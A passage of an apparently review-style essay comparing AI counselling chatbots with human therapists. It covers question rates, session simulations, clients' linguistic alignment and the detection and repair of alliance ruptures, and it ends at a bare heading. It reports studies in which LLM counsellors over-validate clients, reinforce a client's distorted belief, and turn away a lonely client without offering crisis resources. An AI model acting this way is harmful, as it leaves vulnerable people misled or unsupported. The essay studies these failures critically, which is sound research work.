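Baldo and colleagues then tried to make the models' choices more like the clinicians', but left open whether clinicians' habits are the right target. They gave the model each move as a tool, a function it can call while preparing its answer, and required it to call at least one tool before every reply. Each tool came with a description of when to use the move and when to avoid it, and calling it returned a short instruction on how to write the reply.

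The researchers measured the effect by averaging the absolute gap between the model's share and the clinicians' share for each move. The tools reduced the average from 7.83 percentage points to 4.18. Putting the same descriptions of the moves in the model's general instructions reduced it only to 7.28.

Most of the improvement came from GPT, whose deviation fell from 9.26 to 2.18. Sonnet's fell only from 9.49 to 7.53. GLM, which was already the closest to the clinicians, went from 4.75 to 2.84. These figures come from the real sessions, where the models had a clinician's work to follow. In the sessions the models led, which are closer to how people use chatbots, the tools reduced inquiry only from 46.0% to 43.2%.

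It is unclear why tools worked better than written descriptions. Choosing a move before writing may have interrupted a habit of asking another question. The tools also supplied extra instructions after each choice, which the written descriptions apparently did not. In addition, nothing in a list of ten moves particularly steers a model toward asking fewer questions. Chiu and colleagues got a large change from GPT-4 by telling it directly which behaviour to increase. Baldo and colleagues did not report a condition in which they just told the models to ask fewer questions, so whether tools work better than a plain instruction remains untested.

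A model could match the clinicians' overall proportions and still make the right moves at the wrong times. To check timing, the researchers calculated pass@4, the probability that at least one of four attempts at a turn matches the clinician's move. Pass@4 was 55% without tools and 63% with them when a move counted only if at least three of the five psychologists had seen it in the clinician's turn. It was 66% and 73% when one psychologist was enough.

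These percentages overstate how well the replies match the clinicians'. A user receives one reply, not the best of four, and allowing four attempts instead of one raised the rate by as much as 15 points. Matching can also be easy. The classifier found shared understanding in 56.6% of the clinicians' turns, so if one move in common is enough for a match, a program that answered every message with "I see" could match more than half the turns at the first attempt. We also can't tell whether 63% is low or close to the best anyone could do without knowing how often a second clinician, given the same transcript, would choose the first clinician's move.

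### Why the results reversed

Compared with human therapists, the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 asked too few questions and gave too much advice. The models in the 2026 study asked too many questions but planned actions about as often as clinicians. Both research teams suggest that training on people's preferences caused these faults. Chiu and colleagues think it taught models to solve problems, while Baldo and colleagues think it may have taught them to keep probing. Because the two teams explain opposite results the same way, their explanation needs independent support.

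Both the human and the model figures changed. The therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study asked for elaboration 6.6 times over 10 to 12 messages, or roughly 0.6 times per message.

| Comparison | Human questions | Model questions | How the humans replied | What the models had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiu and colleagues | About 44% of turns, experiences only | 30–48% of turns | Speech | Act as a therapist, in the style of earlier replies |
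| Scholich and colleagues | About 0.6 per message | About 0.3 per message | Typing | Answer the client's messages |
| Baldo and colleagues, real sessions | 27.4% of turns | 64.4% of turns | Speech | Write at most two sentences and do one thing per turn |
| Baldo and colleagues, simulated sessions | No human comparison | 46.0% of turns | None | The same |

The categories are not identical, and Scholich and colleagues' raters may have counted several requests in one message. Still, the models' rate was roughly twice as high in Baldo and colleagues' real sessions as in Scholich and colleagues' study, while the humans' rate was roughly half as high. Much of the reversal may therefore come from the change in the humans' rate.

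There are good reasons why therapists would ask fewer questions in Baldo and colleagues' later study. Scholich and colleagues gave therapists a few messages from a stranger they knew nothing about, whereas the clinicians in Baldo and colleagues' transcripts were conducting long sessions, with exercises to run and plans to review. Those clinicians were also speaking. When a therapist says "okay" or "mm-hm" while a client talks, it may appear as a separate turn in the transcript, and the coding instructions allow such a turn to count as shared understanding. A model writing in the same place has to produce a message, and is unlikely to send "mm-hm". If, for example, a third of the clinicians' turns were only acknowledgements, questions would make up 41% of their remaining turns, compared with 27.4% of all their turns. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between speech and text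 may explain some of their results.

The instructions they gave the models also favoured questions. Each reply could have at most two sentences and could do only one of three things, which were to ask, reflect or propose a focus. They told the models that a single question with no preamble was a valid turn, and instructed them to explore specifics and not to quote the client's words back. Many chatbot replies paraphrase, validate, advise and then ask a question. A model that has to choose one of these will often keep the question, because it gives the client something to answer. Chiu and colleagues' experiment suggests that an instruction can have a large enough effect, at least on GPT-4.

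But the prompt can't be the whole explanation. With the same prompt, the models asked questions in 64.4% of turns when they continued real sessions and 46.0% when they led simulated ones. GPT's rate nearly halved. One possible reason is that a model continuing a real session can't build on its own questions. The researchers replace each one with the clinician's actual response, so the model may keep asking for information it would already have if it had been leading.

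The simulated client is a less likely cause of the models' questions, because the models asked the most when they were answering real clients' words. Still, the simulated client could easily draw out questions, since it wrote one or two sentences at a time and was instructed to keep talking for at least 40 messages.

Some evidence suggests that newer models give less advice, even when they aren't told to act as therapists. Gueorguieva and colleagues found advice in 96.0% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies to Reddit posts and 55.2% of those from the later GPT-4o. The share fell from 89.1% to 54.6% between two versions of Llama, and from 99.0% to 81.0% between two versions of Qwen. People labelled the earlier replies, while a language model labelled the later ones, which responded to a different set of posts, so these differences may explain part of the drop.

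There is less evidence that newer models ask too many questions in general. In *HEART*, where people and models continued the same support conversations, the models relied mainly on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, while people spread their replies more evenly over the 15 coded strategies. A strong general tendency to ask questions should have appeared there too. The prompt and the spoken baseline therefore probably explain much of the apparent excess of questions, while changes in the models may explain some of the decline in advice.

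A fairly cheap experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Scholich and colleagues published their scripted messages and encouraged others to try them on new models. Researchers could send both scripts to the three models from the 2026 study, once on their own and once with the two-sentence prompt. They could then code these replies together with the 17 therapists' typed replies, without telling the coders who wrote which.

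If the models asked more questions than the therapists only when given the prompt, the prompt would be responsible. If they asked more with and without it, the models themselves would have changed. If they never asked more than therapists who were also typing, the excess in the later study would probably come from comparing text with speech. Limiting some therapists to two sentences would show whether the limit has the same effect on people.

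This experiment wouldn't settle the finding about skill building, because five or six messages leave little room to start and finish an exercise. Clinicians would have to conduct full typed sessions with the same simulated clients that the models had.

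## Comparisons of whole counselling sessions

In a whole session, the helper's replies can change what the client writes next, an effect that is missed when comparing replies to the same messages. A session can therefore show a conversation drifting. For example, a client may begin by saying only that their sister hasn't phoned, and client and helper may both end up certain that she is cruel. A session can also show one party dominating, by using most of the words or choosing every topic, or the two adjusting to each other, each picking up some of the other's vocabulary, mood or message length. How much a transcript can show about these patterns depends on who wrote the client's turns, and researchers use "session" to mean several quite different things.

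| Material | Who wrote the client's turns | Could the client react to this helper? |
|---|---|---|
| Real client with an AI helper | The person seeking help | Yes |
| Reconstructed session | A person, in an earlier session with a human helper | No, because the client was answering someone else |
| Two models talking to each other | A language model | Yes, but only as a model would |
| Human and AI helpers with one simulated client | A language model | Yes, but only as a model would |

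### One simulated client for both kinds of helper

*A quantitative comparison of AI and human therapists during simulated therapy* compares sessions led by human therapists with sessions led by chatbots, whereas Baldo and colleagues had no clinicians lead sessions with their simulated clients. Nineteen human therapists and 16 chatbots all worked with the same three AI-generated clients, in a total of 103 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps clients examine and change unhelpful patterns of thinking. The chatbots used more words than the humans but took fewer turns. They were also more positive, and their messages were closer to the client's in mood and meaning.

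Two groups then rated the transcripts without knowing who had led each session. Raters with experience of therapy could reliably tell which therapists were AI, and disliked them. Raters without that experience couldn't tell, and preferred the AI sessions. So the preference for AI in ratings of single replies can also hold for whole sessions, at least among inexperienced raters. The experienced raters may have noticed real faults, or they may have marked the sessions down because they recognised a chatbot. Raters generally disliked sessions they believed an AI had led.

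Using the same simulated client makes the comparison fairer in one way, but it may also have favoured the chatbots. A client written by a language model probably uses phrases that other language models would use too, and the chatbots may have matched it closely for that reason.

Simulated clients may also be too easy to help, because a helper who rushes into advice misses little if the client has already explained everything. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Training Tool in Clinical Psychology* (2026), trainees practised on AI clients and described them in interviews. One thought the client "opened up a little bit quicker than a regular person", and others found the replies oddly formal, fast and detailed.

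### Sessions rebuilt from human ones

In *Therapy as an NLP Task*, a team led by Zainab Iftikhar at Brown University tried to use a real client's words without exposing anyone to an untested chatbot. The team worked with an online platform where peer counsellors, who have some CBT training but are not clinicians, hold single sessions by text. Over about 18 months, seven of these counsellors wrote and revised a prompt for running such a session with OpenAI's GPT models. The counsellors tested it by playing the client, using troubles from their own lives.

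The researchers then took 27 sessions that clients had agreed to make public. They picked out each client's main messages about what had happened and what the client thought, felt and did, and gave these to the model one at a time. For example, when the model asked how a thought about a new job made the client feel, the researchers pasted in the client's original message about being worried and stressed.

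Three licensed clinical psychologists rated the human sessions and the rebuilt ones without knowing which were which. They used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which scores 11 skills from 0 to 6. The table gives some of the average scores.

| Skill | Human peer counsellors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the client | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Collaboration | 4.12 | 2.9 |
| Guided discovery (helping clients reach their own conclusions) | 3.90 | 2.5 |
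| Pacing | 3.65 | 3.4 |
| Setting an agenda | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The psychologists marked down both the human counsellors and the model for pacing. The humans wandered off the subject, and the model started CBT before it had enough information. The psychologists also disliked the model's long explanations, which one of them compared to a lecture. Raters tend to reward length when they judge single replies, but over a whole session the long replies left the client with less to do.

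The psychologists agreed fairly well on most skills, with intraclass correlations above 0.60. The main exception was interpersonal effectiveness in the human sessions, where the correlation was 0.26. The peer counsellors made small talk and mentioned their own experiences, which the psychologists sometimes saw as a way of building trust and sometimes as a distraction.

The method probably affected the collaboration scores, but it is hard to say in which direction. A rebuilt client can't lose patience with a lecture or stop answering, so the model avoided some consequences of its behaviour. But the client's messages also never took up what the counsellor had just said, which may have made it look as if the counsellor wasn't involving the client. The researchers also selected messages for their emotional and factual content, so the model had less small talk to respond to than the human counsellors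 did. Some of the rigidity came from the prompt's instruction to move from thoughts to feelings to behaviour and then to challenging the thoughts.

Professionals also preferred the human in a study described in the American Psychiatric Association's *New Research* (2025). Seventy-five mental health professionals and trainees used the same scale to rate only two transcripts of text-based CBT, one from a human therapist and one from an AI. More raters would give a better estimate of professionals' opinions of these two transcripts, but would not show whether other therapists or chatbots would do as well.

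### Breaches of professional standards

*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 27 rebuilt sessions. It combines the psychologists' comments with what the peer counsellors said in weekly meetings about their 110 practice sessions, which also involved Llama and Claude models. Because the two papers share much of their evidence, the later one shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the earlier.

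The researchers identified 15 kinds of violation. Some, such as advice that assumes Western values, are visible in one reply, while others take several turns to appear. For example, the models failed to retain thoughts that clients had disclosed early on. In several sessions, the model repeatedly classified completely different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking". It also tended to endorse whatever clients believed about themselves.

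In one rebuilt session, a client says she feels that her father wishes she had never been born. The chatbot calls this a significant pain, restates the feeling, and says it is a heavy burden. A coder could reasonably mark the restatement as a reflection, since it repeats what she feels without agreeing that it is true. But the psychologists judged that the client was losing touch with reality and that the chatbot had reinforced her belief instead of challenging it. The published excerpt is too short to settle which reading is right, because it doesn't show whether the chatbot ever helped her examine the belief.

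Another client writes that days like this are lonely and too depressing. The chatbot apologises, says it can't provide the help the client needs, and recommends talking to a professional or someone they trust. One psychologist pointed out that the client had been describing rejection and that the chatbot had now rejected them too, without even giving a crisis number. The reply is a cautious refusal when read alone, but it looks much worse after the chatbot has invited the client to confide in it.

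The paper gives no rates for these violations and has no human comparison group. In the earlier study, the psychologists also found serious mistakes by the human counsellors. One treated self-harm as a normal response to stress, and both the human and the model missed it when a client said they had nothing other than drugs. The researchers say over-validation was more common in the model's sessions, but they don't say by how much.

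Iftikhar and colleagues classify phrases such as "I understand" as deceptive empathy when a model writes them, because they believe a model has no self that could understand. The same phrases would be unremarkable from a peer counsellor. The classification rests on an ethical position about AI, which comparing transcripts can't settle. Their other findings show that models still failed after months of work on the prompts, though developers have since replaced those models.

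### Models talking to models

Researchers can produce hundreds of sessions cheaply by having language models play both therapist and client. In *Introducing CounseLLMe* (2025), De Duro, Improta and Stella generated 400 conversations about depression, half in English and half in Italian, with one model as therapist and another as patient. Each model wrote ten messages per conversation. They compared the English conversations with 24 human ones from HOPE, a collection of counselling transcripts taken from YouTube.

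The researchers counted words associated with eight basic emotions and checked whether each emotion occurred more often than chance would predict. By this measure, trust appeared in about 20% of the models' messages and 24% of the human ones. The simulated patients also used "I" about as often as the human patients did, but they seldom said "we". They showed almost no anger, which appeared in about 10% of human messages in the middle of a conversation.

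The missing anger matters because an angry client tests a helper in ways that a sad, cooperative one does not. But part of the difference in emotion may come from how the researchers prepared the data. They divided each human conversation into ten equal parts to match the models' ten rounds, so the parts of a long conversation would have contained a lot of text, and emotions are easier to detect statistically in longer texts.

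In some of the Italian conversations, the two models swapped roles, even though the researchers had inserted a reminder of each model's role before the eighth round. Examining a single reply could hardly have revealed this problem. It mainly affects studies that use two models to simulate counselling, since a real client is unlikely to start acting as the therapist when the chatbot mixes up the roles.

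Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feel the Difference?*, tracked emotion through sessions in more detail. They collected 76 videos of CBT from YouTube and Vimeo, released the transcripts as a dataset called RealCBT, and compared 58 of them with model-written sessions on similar problems from the CACTUS dataset. They used a dictionary that scores words for valence (how pleasant they are), arousal (how excited) and dominance (how much in control). They averaged these scores over a ten-word window that moved through each speaker's words, which produced a curve, or emotional arc, for each speaker. The dictionary scores words individually, so in the invented exchange, "angry" would get its usual score even though the sleepless carer says "I'm not angry with him".

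The model-written counsellors used more pleasant words than the human ones, averaging 0.31 against 0.23 on a scale from −1 to 1, and their tone varied less. The simulated clients' valence, however, varied slightly more than the human clients', although the difference was significant in only one of ten comparisons. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that real sessions have greater emotional variability therefore doesn't hold for every measure. More consistently, simulated clients returned to their usual valence faster after a change, which fits the trainees' impression that AI clients were unusually easy to work with.

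The researchers also correlated the arcs of different sessions. For clients' valence, the average correlation was 0.014 between a real and a simulated client, and 0.015 between two real clients. The researchers interpret the first figure as a failure to reproduce real emotional trajectories, but a perfectly realistic simulation would also have produced a correlation near zero, because the real clients had no common arc.

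The simulated clients resembled one another more, at 0.215. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe this as limited consistency, but consistency between clients isn't obviously desirable. The resemblance may mean that model-written sessions tend to follow a similar course whatever the client's problem. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that single replies follow a template, and whole sessions could be following a weaker one.

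Some of the human sessions in RealCBT are probably demonstrations, in which a cooperative client helps to show a technique. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call the sessions authentic, but one of the terms they used to find the videos was "CBT role play". The sessions last 16 minutes on average, and 69 of the 76 clients have a positive attitude to the session. If some are demonstrations, actual therapy may differ even more from the simulations. The counsellors in the videos spoke 57% of the words, so a chatbot that produces more than half of the words in a conversation isn't necessarily behaving unlike a therapist.

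RealCBT has nevertheless become a standard for judging newer simulations. Chai, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* to assess six synthetic datasets, including one they had designed to contain alliance ruptures. The human sessions averaged 97.6 turns, while the synthetic datasets averaged between 18.8 and 52.2. A session of 19 turns leaves much less room than one of 98 for a client's trust to change gradually.

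### Real clients who talk with AI

Only conversations with real clients can show how a person adjusts to a chatbot. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress each had one CBT session with a chatbot. The researchers compared the chatbot's skills with averages from published studies of human therapists. But those therapists had seen different people in different circumstances, so any difference in skills could come partly from the clients.

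*AI counsellors exaggerate linguistic qualities of human counsellors* (2026) uses much larger samples of written conversations in Chinese, with hundreds between clients and human counsellors and thousands between clients and AI counsellors. Both kinds of counsellor tended to write predictable messages and express positive feelings. Surprisingly, clients aligned more with AI counsellors than with human ones, even where the AI behaved differently from human counsellors.

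Linguistic alignment, also called entrainment or accommodation, is the tendency of people in conversation to become more alike in their wording, style or tone. It is unrelated to the alignment of AI with human values. Studies of how closely AI helpers align with clients have produced conflicting results. Saha and colleagues found that AI replies to Reddit posts matched the style of the posts 9% more closely than community members' replies did. In the study with three simulated clients, the chatbots also matched their clients more closely than human therapists did.

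USC Viterbi's *Can AI Be Your Therapist?* reports the opposite. In research by Mina Kian, Kaleen Shrestha and Maja Matarić, 26 university students did CBT exercises with GPT-3.5, and the model entrained less than therapists and Reddit supporters did. The tasks may explain some of the disagreement, because a model guiding someone through a set exercise has steps to cover, while a model answering one post has only the post to work from. The studies also measured different things, including use of small words such as "the" and "but", similarity of meaning, and tone.

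*Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (Chiang, Laban and Gunes, 2025) compared what 21 students told a robot running GPT-3.5 with questions that people had posted for therapists online. Topics from the online questions covered 90.88% of the students' disclosures. This suggests that people bring similar troubles to robots and therapists, but similarity between two collections of conversations doesn't show that anyone adapted to a conversation partner.

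The Chinese study does concern adaptation between partners, but it is based on real-world conversations, and people who take their troubles to an AI may differ from those who go to a counsellor. They may be younger, more used to typing, or already inclined to write as chatbots do. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* found that the AI's advantage over human listeners came mainly from participants who had wanted to talk to an AI and got one. An automatic judge's ratings of the AI's replies suggested that these participants experienced similar replies more favourably, rather than receiving better ones.

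### Rapport, deference or text style

If clients do align more with AI, it could be because they feel understood, because they defer to a machine that sounds confident, or because the chatbot's messages are easy to echo. These explanations have very different implications for the client, and a single alignment score can't show which applies.

Text style is the easiest explanation to check. Chatbots' longer messages contain more words for the client to repeat by chance. Researchers can estimate this effect by pairing each client message with a message of similar length that the same helper sent to a different client. Only similarity above the level found in these pairs would count as alignment.

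Chatbots also restate what clients say. Suppose a carer writes "I lie there listening", the chatbot answers "You're listening every night", and the carer replies "Yes, listening for the stairs." The carer used "listening" first, so it would be a mistake to count the reply as adopting the chatbot's word. Counting only words that the helper introduced would avoid this.

General similarity can also hide what happens from one turn to the next. A transition analysis can detect this by comparing how often the client uses a feature, such as a tentative word like "maybe", just after the helper has used it and at other times. The figures below are invented.

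| | After a helper turn with "maybe" | After a helper turn without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients of a human counsellor | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Clients of a chatbot | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

If the chatbot says "maybe" in about half its turns, its clients will sound very similar to it overall. But they respond much less to individual turns than the counsellor's clients do. They may have settled on a way of writing to chatbots before the conversation began.

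Any alignment that remains after these checks may reflect how much clients write rather than rapport. Kian and colleagues found that stronger entrainment went with more self-disclosure and engagement, as we would expect if it reflected rapport. But people who write more also tend to disclose more, and they give a program more text in which to find similarities. A fairer test would compare clients who wrote about the same amount and ask them afterwards how well the helper had understood them.

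Deference is harder to separate from rapport because both can lead a client to adopt the helper's words. If the helper says the carer is "on watch", and the carer replies that they are on watch even when their brother stays over, the phrase has helped them say more. But if the helper calls the problem "anxiety", and the carer starts writing about "my anxiety" and stops mentioning the stairs, the helper's description has replaced the carer's own. A conversation analyst could distinguish these cases by reading the next few turns, and a coder could record whether the client still mentions their original concern.

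An experiment could test deference more directly. Researchers would randomly assign people with everyday troubles to a human or an AI helper, with both writing messages of similar length. At a set point, the helper would give a slightly wrong paraphrase, such as saying that the carer can't fall asleep because they're worried about work. If the people who align most with the AI are also the least likely to correct it, deference becomes a more plausible explanation. Telling some participants that the AI's messages come from a person would show whether alignment depends on the wording or on who they think wrote it.

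Only the experiment requires new conversations. Researchers could already check message length, borrowed words and turn-by-turn response in the Chinese transcripts. Until they do, text style is the safest of the three explanations to assume, because it requires no claim about what the clients thought of the counsellor.

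## Studies of alliance ruptures and their repair

A carer who adopts a chatbot's description of the problem and stops mentioning the stairs may be deferring to it. Psychotherapy researchers count some deference of this kind as an alliance rupture. Their manual for finding ruptures, the Rupture Resolution Rating System (3RS), describes client behaviours that suggest a strained alliance and therapist behaviours that may restore it. In autumn 2026, one team used the manual to test language models on written scenarios, and another used it to build simulated clients that can act hurt by what a counsellor says.

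### How the 3RS works

The manual divides ruptures into withdrawal and confrontation. *Renegotiating tasks or goals as rupture repair* (Muran, 2022) describes withdrawal as a movement away from the other person or the work, and confrontation as a movement against them. Either party can withdraw, by shutting down the work, avoiding it or hiding what they feel. A chatbot could therefore begin a rupture. By this definition, one did so in Iftikhar and colleagues' study when it told a lonely client that it couldn't provide the help they needed.

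*Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (Lee, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists the manual's 14 markers, seven of each kind. The invented examples below show different ways the sleepless carer might react to the chatbot.

| Kind | Marker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Denial | "No, nothing's wrong. I was just tired last night." |
| Withdrawal | Minimal response | "Maybe. Thanks." |
| Withdrawal | Abstract communication | "I suppose caring always changes the roles in a family." |
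| Withdrawal | Avoidant storytelling | Asked about the fall, the carer describes a neighbour's new kitchen at length. |
| Withdrawal | Deferential | "Great idea, I'll definitely do the breathing tonight." |
| Withdrawal | Content–affect split | "Dad went down the stairs on his back, haha." |
| Withdrawal | Self-criticism | "Other people manage this. I'm just weak." |
| Confrontation | Rejecting an intervention | "I'm not doing breathing exercises." |
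| Confrontation | Defensiveness | "I already keep regular hours, so it's nothing I've done." |
| Confrontation | Efforts to control | "Stop asking questions and give me three things to do." |
| Confrontation | Complaint about the helper | "You don't read what I write." |
| Confrontation | Complaint about activities | "These exercises are for people with ordinary insomnia." |
| Confrontation | Complaint about arrangements | "I can't sit and type every night at eleven." |
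| Confrontation | Complaint about progress | "We've talked all week and I'm sleeping worse." |

A coder could learn little from most of these lines without the rest of the conversation. "Maybe. Thanks." is a minimal response from someone whose first message was 43 words long, but it may be a full answer from someone who always writes that way. A coder could also mistake the deferential line for a success if they forget that the carer has no trouble falling asleep.

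The manual also lists ten things a therapist can do about a rupture. Four deal with the work done in therapy: clearing up a misunderstanding, changing the task or goal, explaining the reason for the task, and steering the client back to it. With the carer, a helper could drop the breathing exercise and ask about the stairs.

Another four deal with what has happened between therapist and client. The therapist can admit their own part in the problem, say how the exchange has felt to them, tell the client that it makes sense to be guarded, or invite the client to say what they think or feel about the therapist or the work. The last two strategies connect the rupture to a pattern, either between client and therapist or in the client's other relationships. A language model can word all ten, but a chatbot that describes how the exchange has felt would be claiming an experience it may not have.

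Coders usually work through a session in short segments. *The role of interpersonal coordination dynamics in alliance rupture and repair processes*, a review of 17 studies, found that most used the 3RS and nine followed its recommendation to code every five minutes. Others coded every 30 seconds or measured each rupture from its first sign to the first sign of a resolution.

Coders also make overall ratings. According to *Mentalization-based treatment versus bona fide treatment for patients with borderline personality disorder*, the protocol for a German trial, they rate, on a scale of 1 to 5, how much the markers affected the alliance, how far the therapist caused or worsened the ruptures, and how well the therapist and patient resolved them. The protocol gives a high reliability of 0.85 to 0.98, but this applies to counts and overall ratings, not to where coders placed each rupture.

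The five-minute segment doesn't suit a text chat, where a client may take ten minutes over one message or come back to it the next morning. Measuring each rupture from beginning to end would work better and also show which of the helper's turns came just before it.

### Why satisfaction scores miss polite compliance

Deferential clients pose the biggest problem for anyone who relies on ratings. Muran describes withdrawal as a pursuit of relatedness at the expense of self-definition, which means the client keeps things pleasant by not saying what they want. When the same client answers a satisfaction survey, they have the same reasons to be polite. People may feel less need to please a program than a therapist, but a tired user might still click "very helpful" to end the conversation.

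Tsakalidis, Atzil-Slonim and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Identification of Ruptures in Transcribed Psychotherapy Sessions*, print part of a session that shows how quiet a rupture can be. A client says they are the only one in the marriage whose needs get dismissed and they feel too tired to do anything. The therapist points out that the client reported feeling closer to their husband last time, and adds, "didn't you?" The client agrees, says they should try to get closer to him, and adds that maybe they are wrong. When the therapist asks how things are with other people, the client answers, "I don't know."

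The client reported a rupture after this exchange, but the therapist did not, and nothing in it looks like a quarrel. Many coders would probably have marked the client's sudden agreement as a sign of rupture, since it reverses what the client had just been saying.

The excerpt comes from a collection of Hebrew-language sessions at a university training clinic. After each session, the client and therapist separately answered one question about whether they had experienced any tension, misunderstanding, conflict or disagreement in the relationship. Tsakalidis and colleagues counted any answer above 1 on a five-point scale as a rupture. Both client and therapist answered for 801 sessions.

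| | Therapist reported a rupture | Therapist reported none |
|---|---|---|
| Client reported a rupture | 108 | 72 |
| Client reported none | 280 | 341 |

The therapists missed the rupture in 72 (40%) of the 180 sessions in which the client reported one. In another 280 sessions, only the therapist reported a rupture. Client and therapist agreed on whether a rupture had occurred in 56% of sessions, compared with 51% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.11.

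Some of the 280 clients may have hidden their dissatisfaction even on the questionnaire, or may not have recognised it. Some of the therapists may also have seen tension that wasn't there, because they were trained to look for it. The table doesn't show which of these happened. It does show that asking one party, even directly about tension, is a poor way to find out what the other noticed, and a general satisfaction score would probably be worse.

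### Early automatic detection in human sessions

The clinic had collected these answers as part of its routine monitoring of clients' progress. Tsakalidis and colleagues used them, with 849 usable sessions from 68 clients, to train the first program for detecting ruptures in therapy transcripts. They always tested the program on a client whose sessions had been left out of training. The program turned every word into a list of 100 numbers and averaged the lists over the whole session. Averaging kept the computation simple but discarded word order. A session in which the client objected and the therapist then gave advice would have had the same average as one with the same words in which the advice came first.

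The results were modest. The researchers used an F-score, which falls when a program misses ruptures or raises false alarms. The program's best score for predicting clients' reports was 61.9, compared with 59.0 for a rule that always answered "no rupture". For therapists' reports, the scores were 46.7 and 37.5.

The paper gives more prominence to another result: the version trained on therapists' reports flagged 29 of the 72 sessions (40%) in which only the client had reported a rupture. Catching 40% of the ruptures that therapists miss would be valuable, but the figure means little without the rate of false alarms. For the 341 sessions in which neither party reported a rupture, the paper gives only the combined results of this version and the version trained on clients' reports. Neither version flagged 205 of these sessions, both flagged 10, and they disagreed on the other 126. If the therapist-trained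 version raised all the alarms in those 126 sessions, it also flagged 40% of the sessions with no reported rupture.

The researchers also report 83.6% accuracy on 274 clearer sessions, in which the client and therapist agreed, as did the two versions of the program. Always answering "no rupture" would have been right for 78.5% of these sessions. The published figures imply that the program found 24 of the 59 ruptures in this group.

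In *Using Topic Models to Identify Clients' Functioning Levels and Alliance Ruptures*, Atzil-Slonim, Juravski and colleagues took a related approach, looking for the conversation topics that best identified ruptures in 873 sessions. Topics can help a supervisor choose which sessions to review, but they don't locate the turn where something went wrong. Today's language models can read a session in order, so they at least have access to the evidence that these earlier methods discarded.

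### Experts and models on the same written ruptures

Lee and colleagues wrote 21 conversations between a client and a chatbot, each about five turns long, by adapting material from the 3RS manual. Fourteen contained a single marker and seven contained a combination of markers. A clinician on the team checked the conversations.

Twenty-two experts, including psychologists, social workers and doctoral students, each worked through seven conversations in a video call of about an hour. They sorted each rupture into one of six broad categories, such as avoidance or dissatisfaction, and chose a specific marker. They explained how they would respond, then rated replies from three models. The models also sorted the ruptures. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the label the researchers had assigned to each conversation.

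| | Broad category | Exact marker |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 73.4 | 55.8 |
| ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking | 100 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 100 | 100 |

These figures can't show that the models recognise ruptures better than experts do, because the researchers wrote the conversations to illustrate the manual's markers and then gave the models the manual's definitions in the prompt. Matching the two tests reading comprehension, which the models are good at. The nine of 22 experts with little or no familiarity with the 3RS matched the broad category in 63.5% of their answers, compared with 80.2% for the experts who knew it better. Years of clinical experience made no significant difference, so the test partly measured knowledge of the manual's vocabulary.

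Some of the labels are also doubtful. The researchers wrote one conversation to show defensiveness, a form of confrontation, but all seven experts who read it chose minimal response, a form of withdrawal. In another, labeled avoidant storytelling, six of the seven thought the client was rejecting the chatbot's suggestion. These two conversations accounted for about a third of the experts' mistakes on the broad categories. When every expert rejects a label, the label may well be wrong. In the Hebrew sessions, researchers could at least compare a label with what the client reported, but they can't do that with a fictional client.

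Lee and colleagues also compared the reasons the experts and models gave. The models tended to quote a phrase and assign it to a category, while the experts combined clues from several turns and often said they were unsure. One expert noticed a client laughing about a fight with her sister and thought the humour didn't fit the story. Another thought the same client might be sarcastic. A third said that short answers would count as disengagement only if the client usually wrote more, which nobody could tell from five turns.

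The researchers conclude that the models relied on explicit wording while the experts interpreted the relationship. That may be true, but a model's brief explanation isn't a reliable record of how it chose its answer. The experts were also thinking aloud in an interview, which gives people more chance to express doubts.

### How the models tried to resolve the ruptures

For each conversation, the models chose one of the ten strategies in the manual, gave a reason, and wrote the chatbot's next message. Their choices were repetitive. ChatGPT told the client that their guardedness made sense in 10 of the 21 conversations, and Gemini changed the task or goal in 11. Claude used eight of the strategies, more than either of the other models, and most often admitted the chatbot's own part in the problem. The experts as a group used all ten.

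This comparison favours the experts. An expert could describe a series of steps, such as validating the complaint, explaining the exercise and asking a question, and the researchers coded every strategy they recognised, whereas each model was limited to one. Combining the answers of 22 people will also produce a wide range of strategies even if each person has a favourite. It would have been fairer to compare each model with individual experts who had also chosen a single strategy.

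The experts rated the models' replies 2.99 out of 5 for effectiveness on average. Claude averaged 3.14, Gemini 2.95 and ChatGPT 2.88, but the overall difference between models fell just short of statistical significance. Several experts liked the replies as a first response because they thought the replies acknowledged the problem and were unlikely to make it worse.

The experts' most common complaint was that the models acknowledged the strain and then proposed a solution before finding out what the client felt. In one conversation, the client wanted to give more background, but the model still urged them to do an activity twice a week. Experts also objected that the models told clients how they felt instead of asking, and that they stayed on the surface of the problem. Many found the writing mechanical, and one compared it to a flow chart.

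One expert thought the moment called for affirming the client's view, but others said that a chatbot that always agrees never challenges anybody and may seem not to be listening. Another said that an apology looks like panic if the chatbot tries to put things right only after the client says it sounds insincere. This matters for testing because a chatbot that apologises whenever someone complains may handle confrontation fairly well and still miss every withdrawal, since a client who withdraws doesn't complain.

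The average of 2.99 is hard to interpret because nobody rated a human reply. The experts might have given another therapist's message 4.5, or 3.2. They rated the models' replies just after explaining what they would do themselves, so they may have marked down replies that took a different approach. They also seem to have known that a model wrote the replies, since one called them "better than expected for AI". Eight of the 22 experts had a negative view of AI in counselling.

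The task may also explain some of the haste. A model that has only one message to deal with a rupture has a reason to include a solution, just as a model answering a forum post has a reason to cover everything at once. The experts described resolution as trying something and adjusting to the client's reaction. To compare experts with models, researchers could ask some experts to write the next message under the same conditions as the models, then have others rate all the messages without knowing who wrote them. A person or model playing the client would then have to answer, because whether a message resolved the rupture depends on the client's reaction.

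### A simulated client who can take offence

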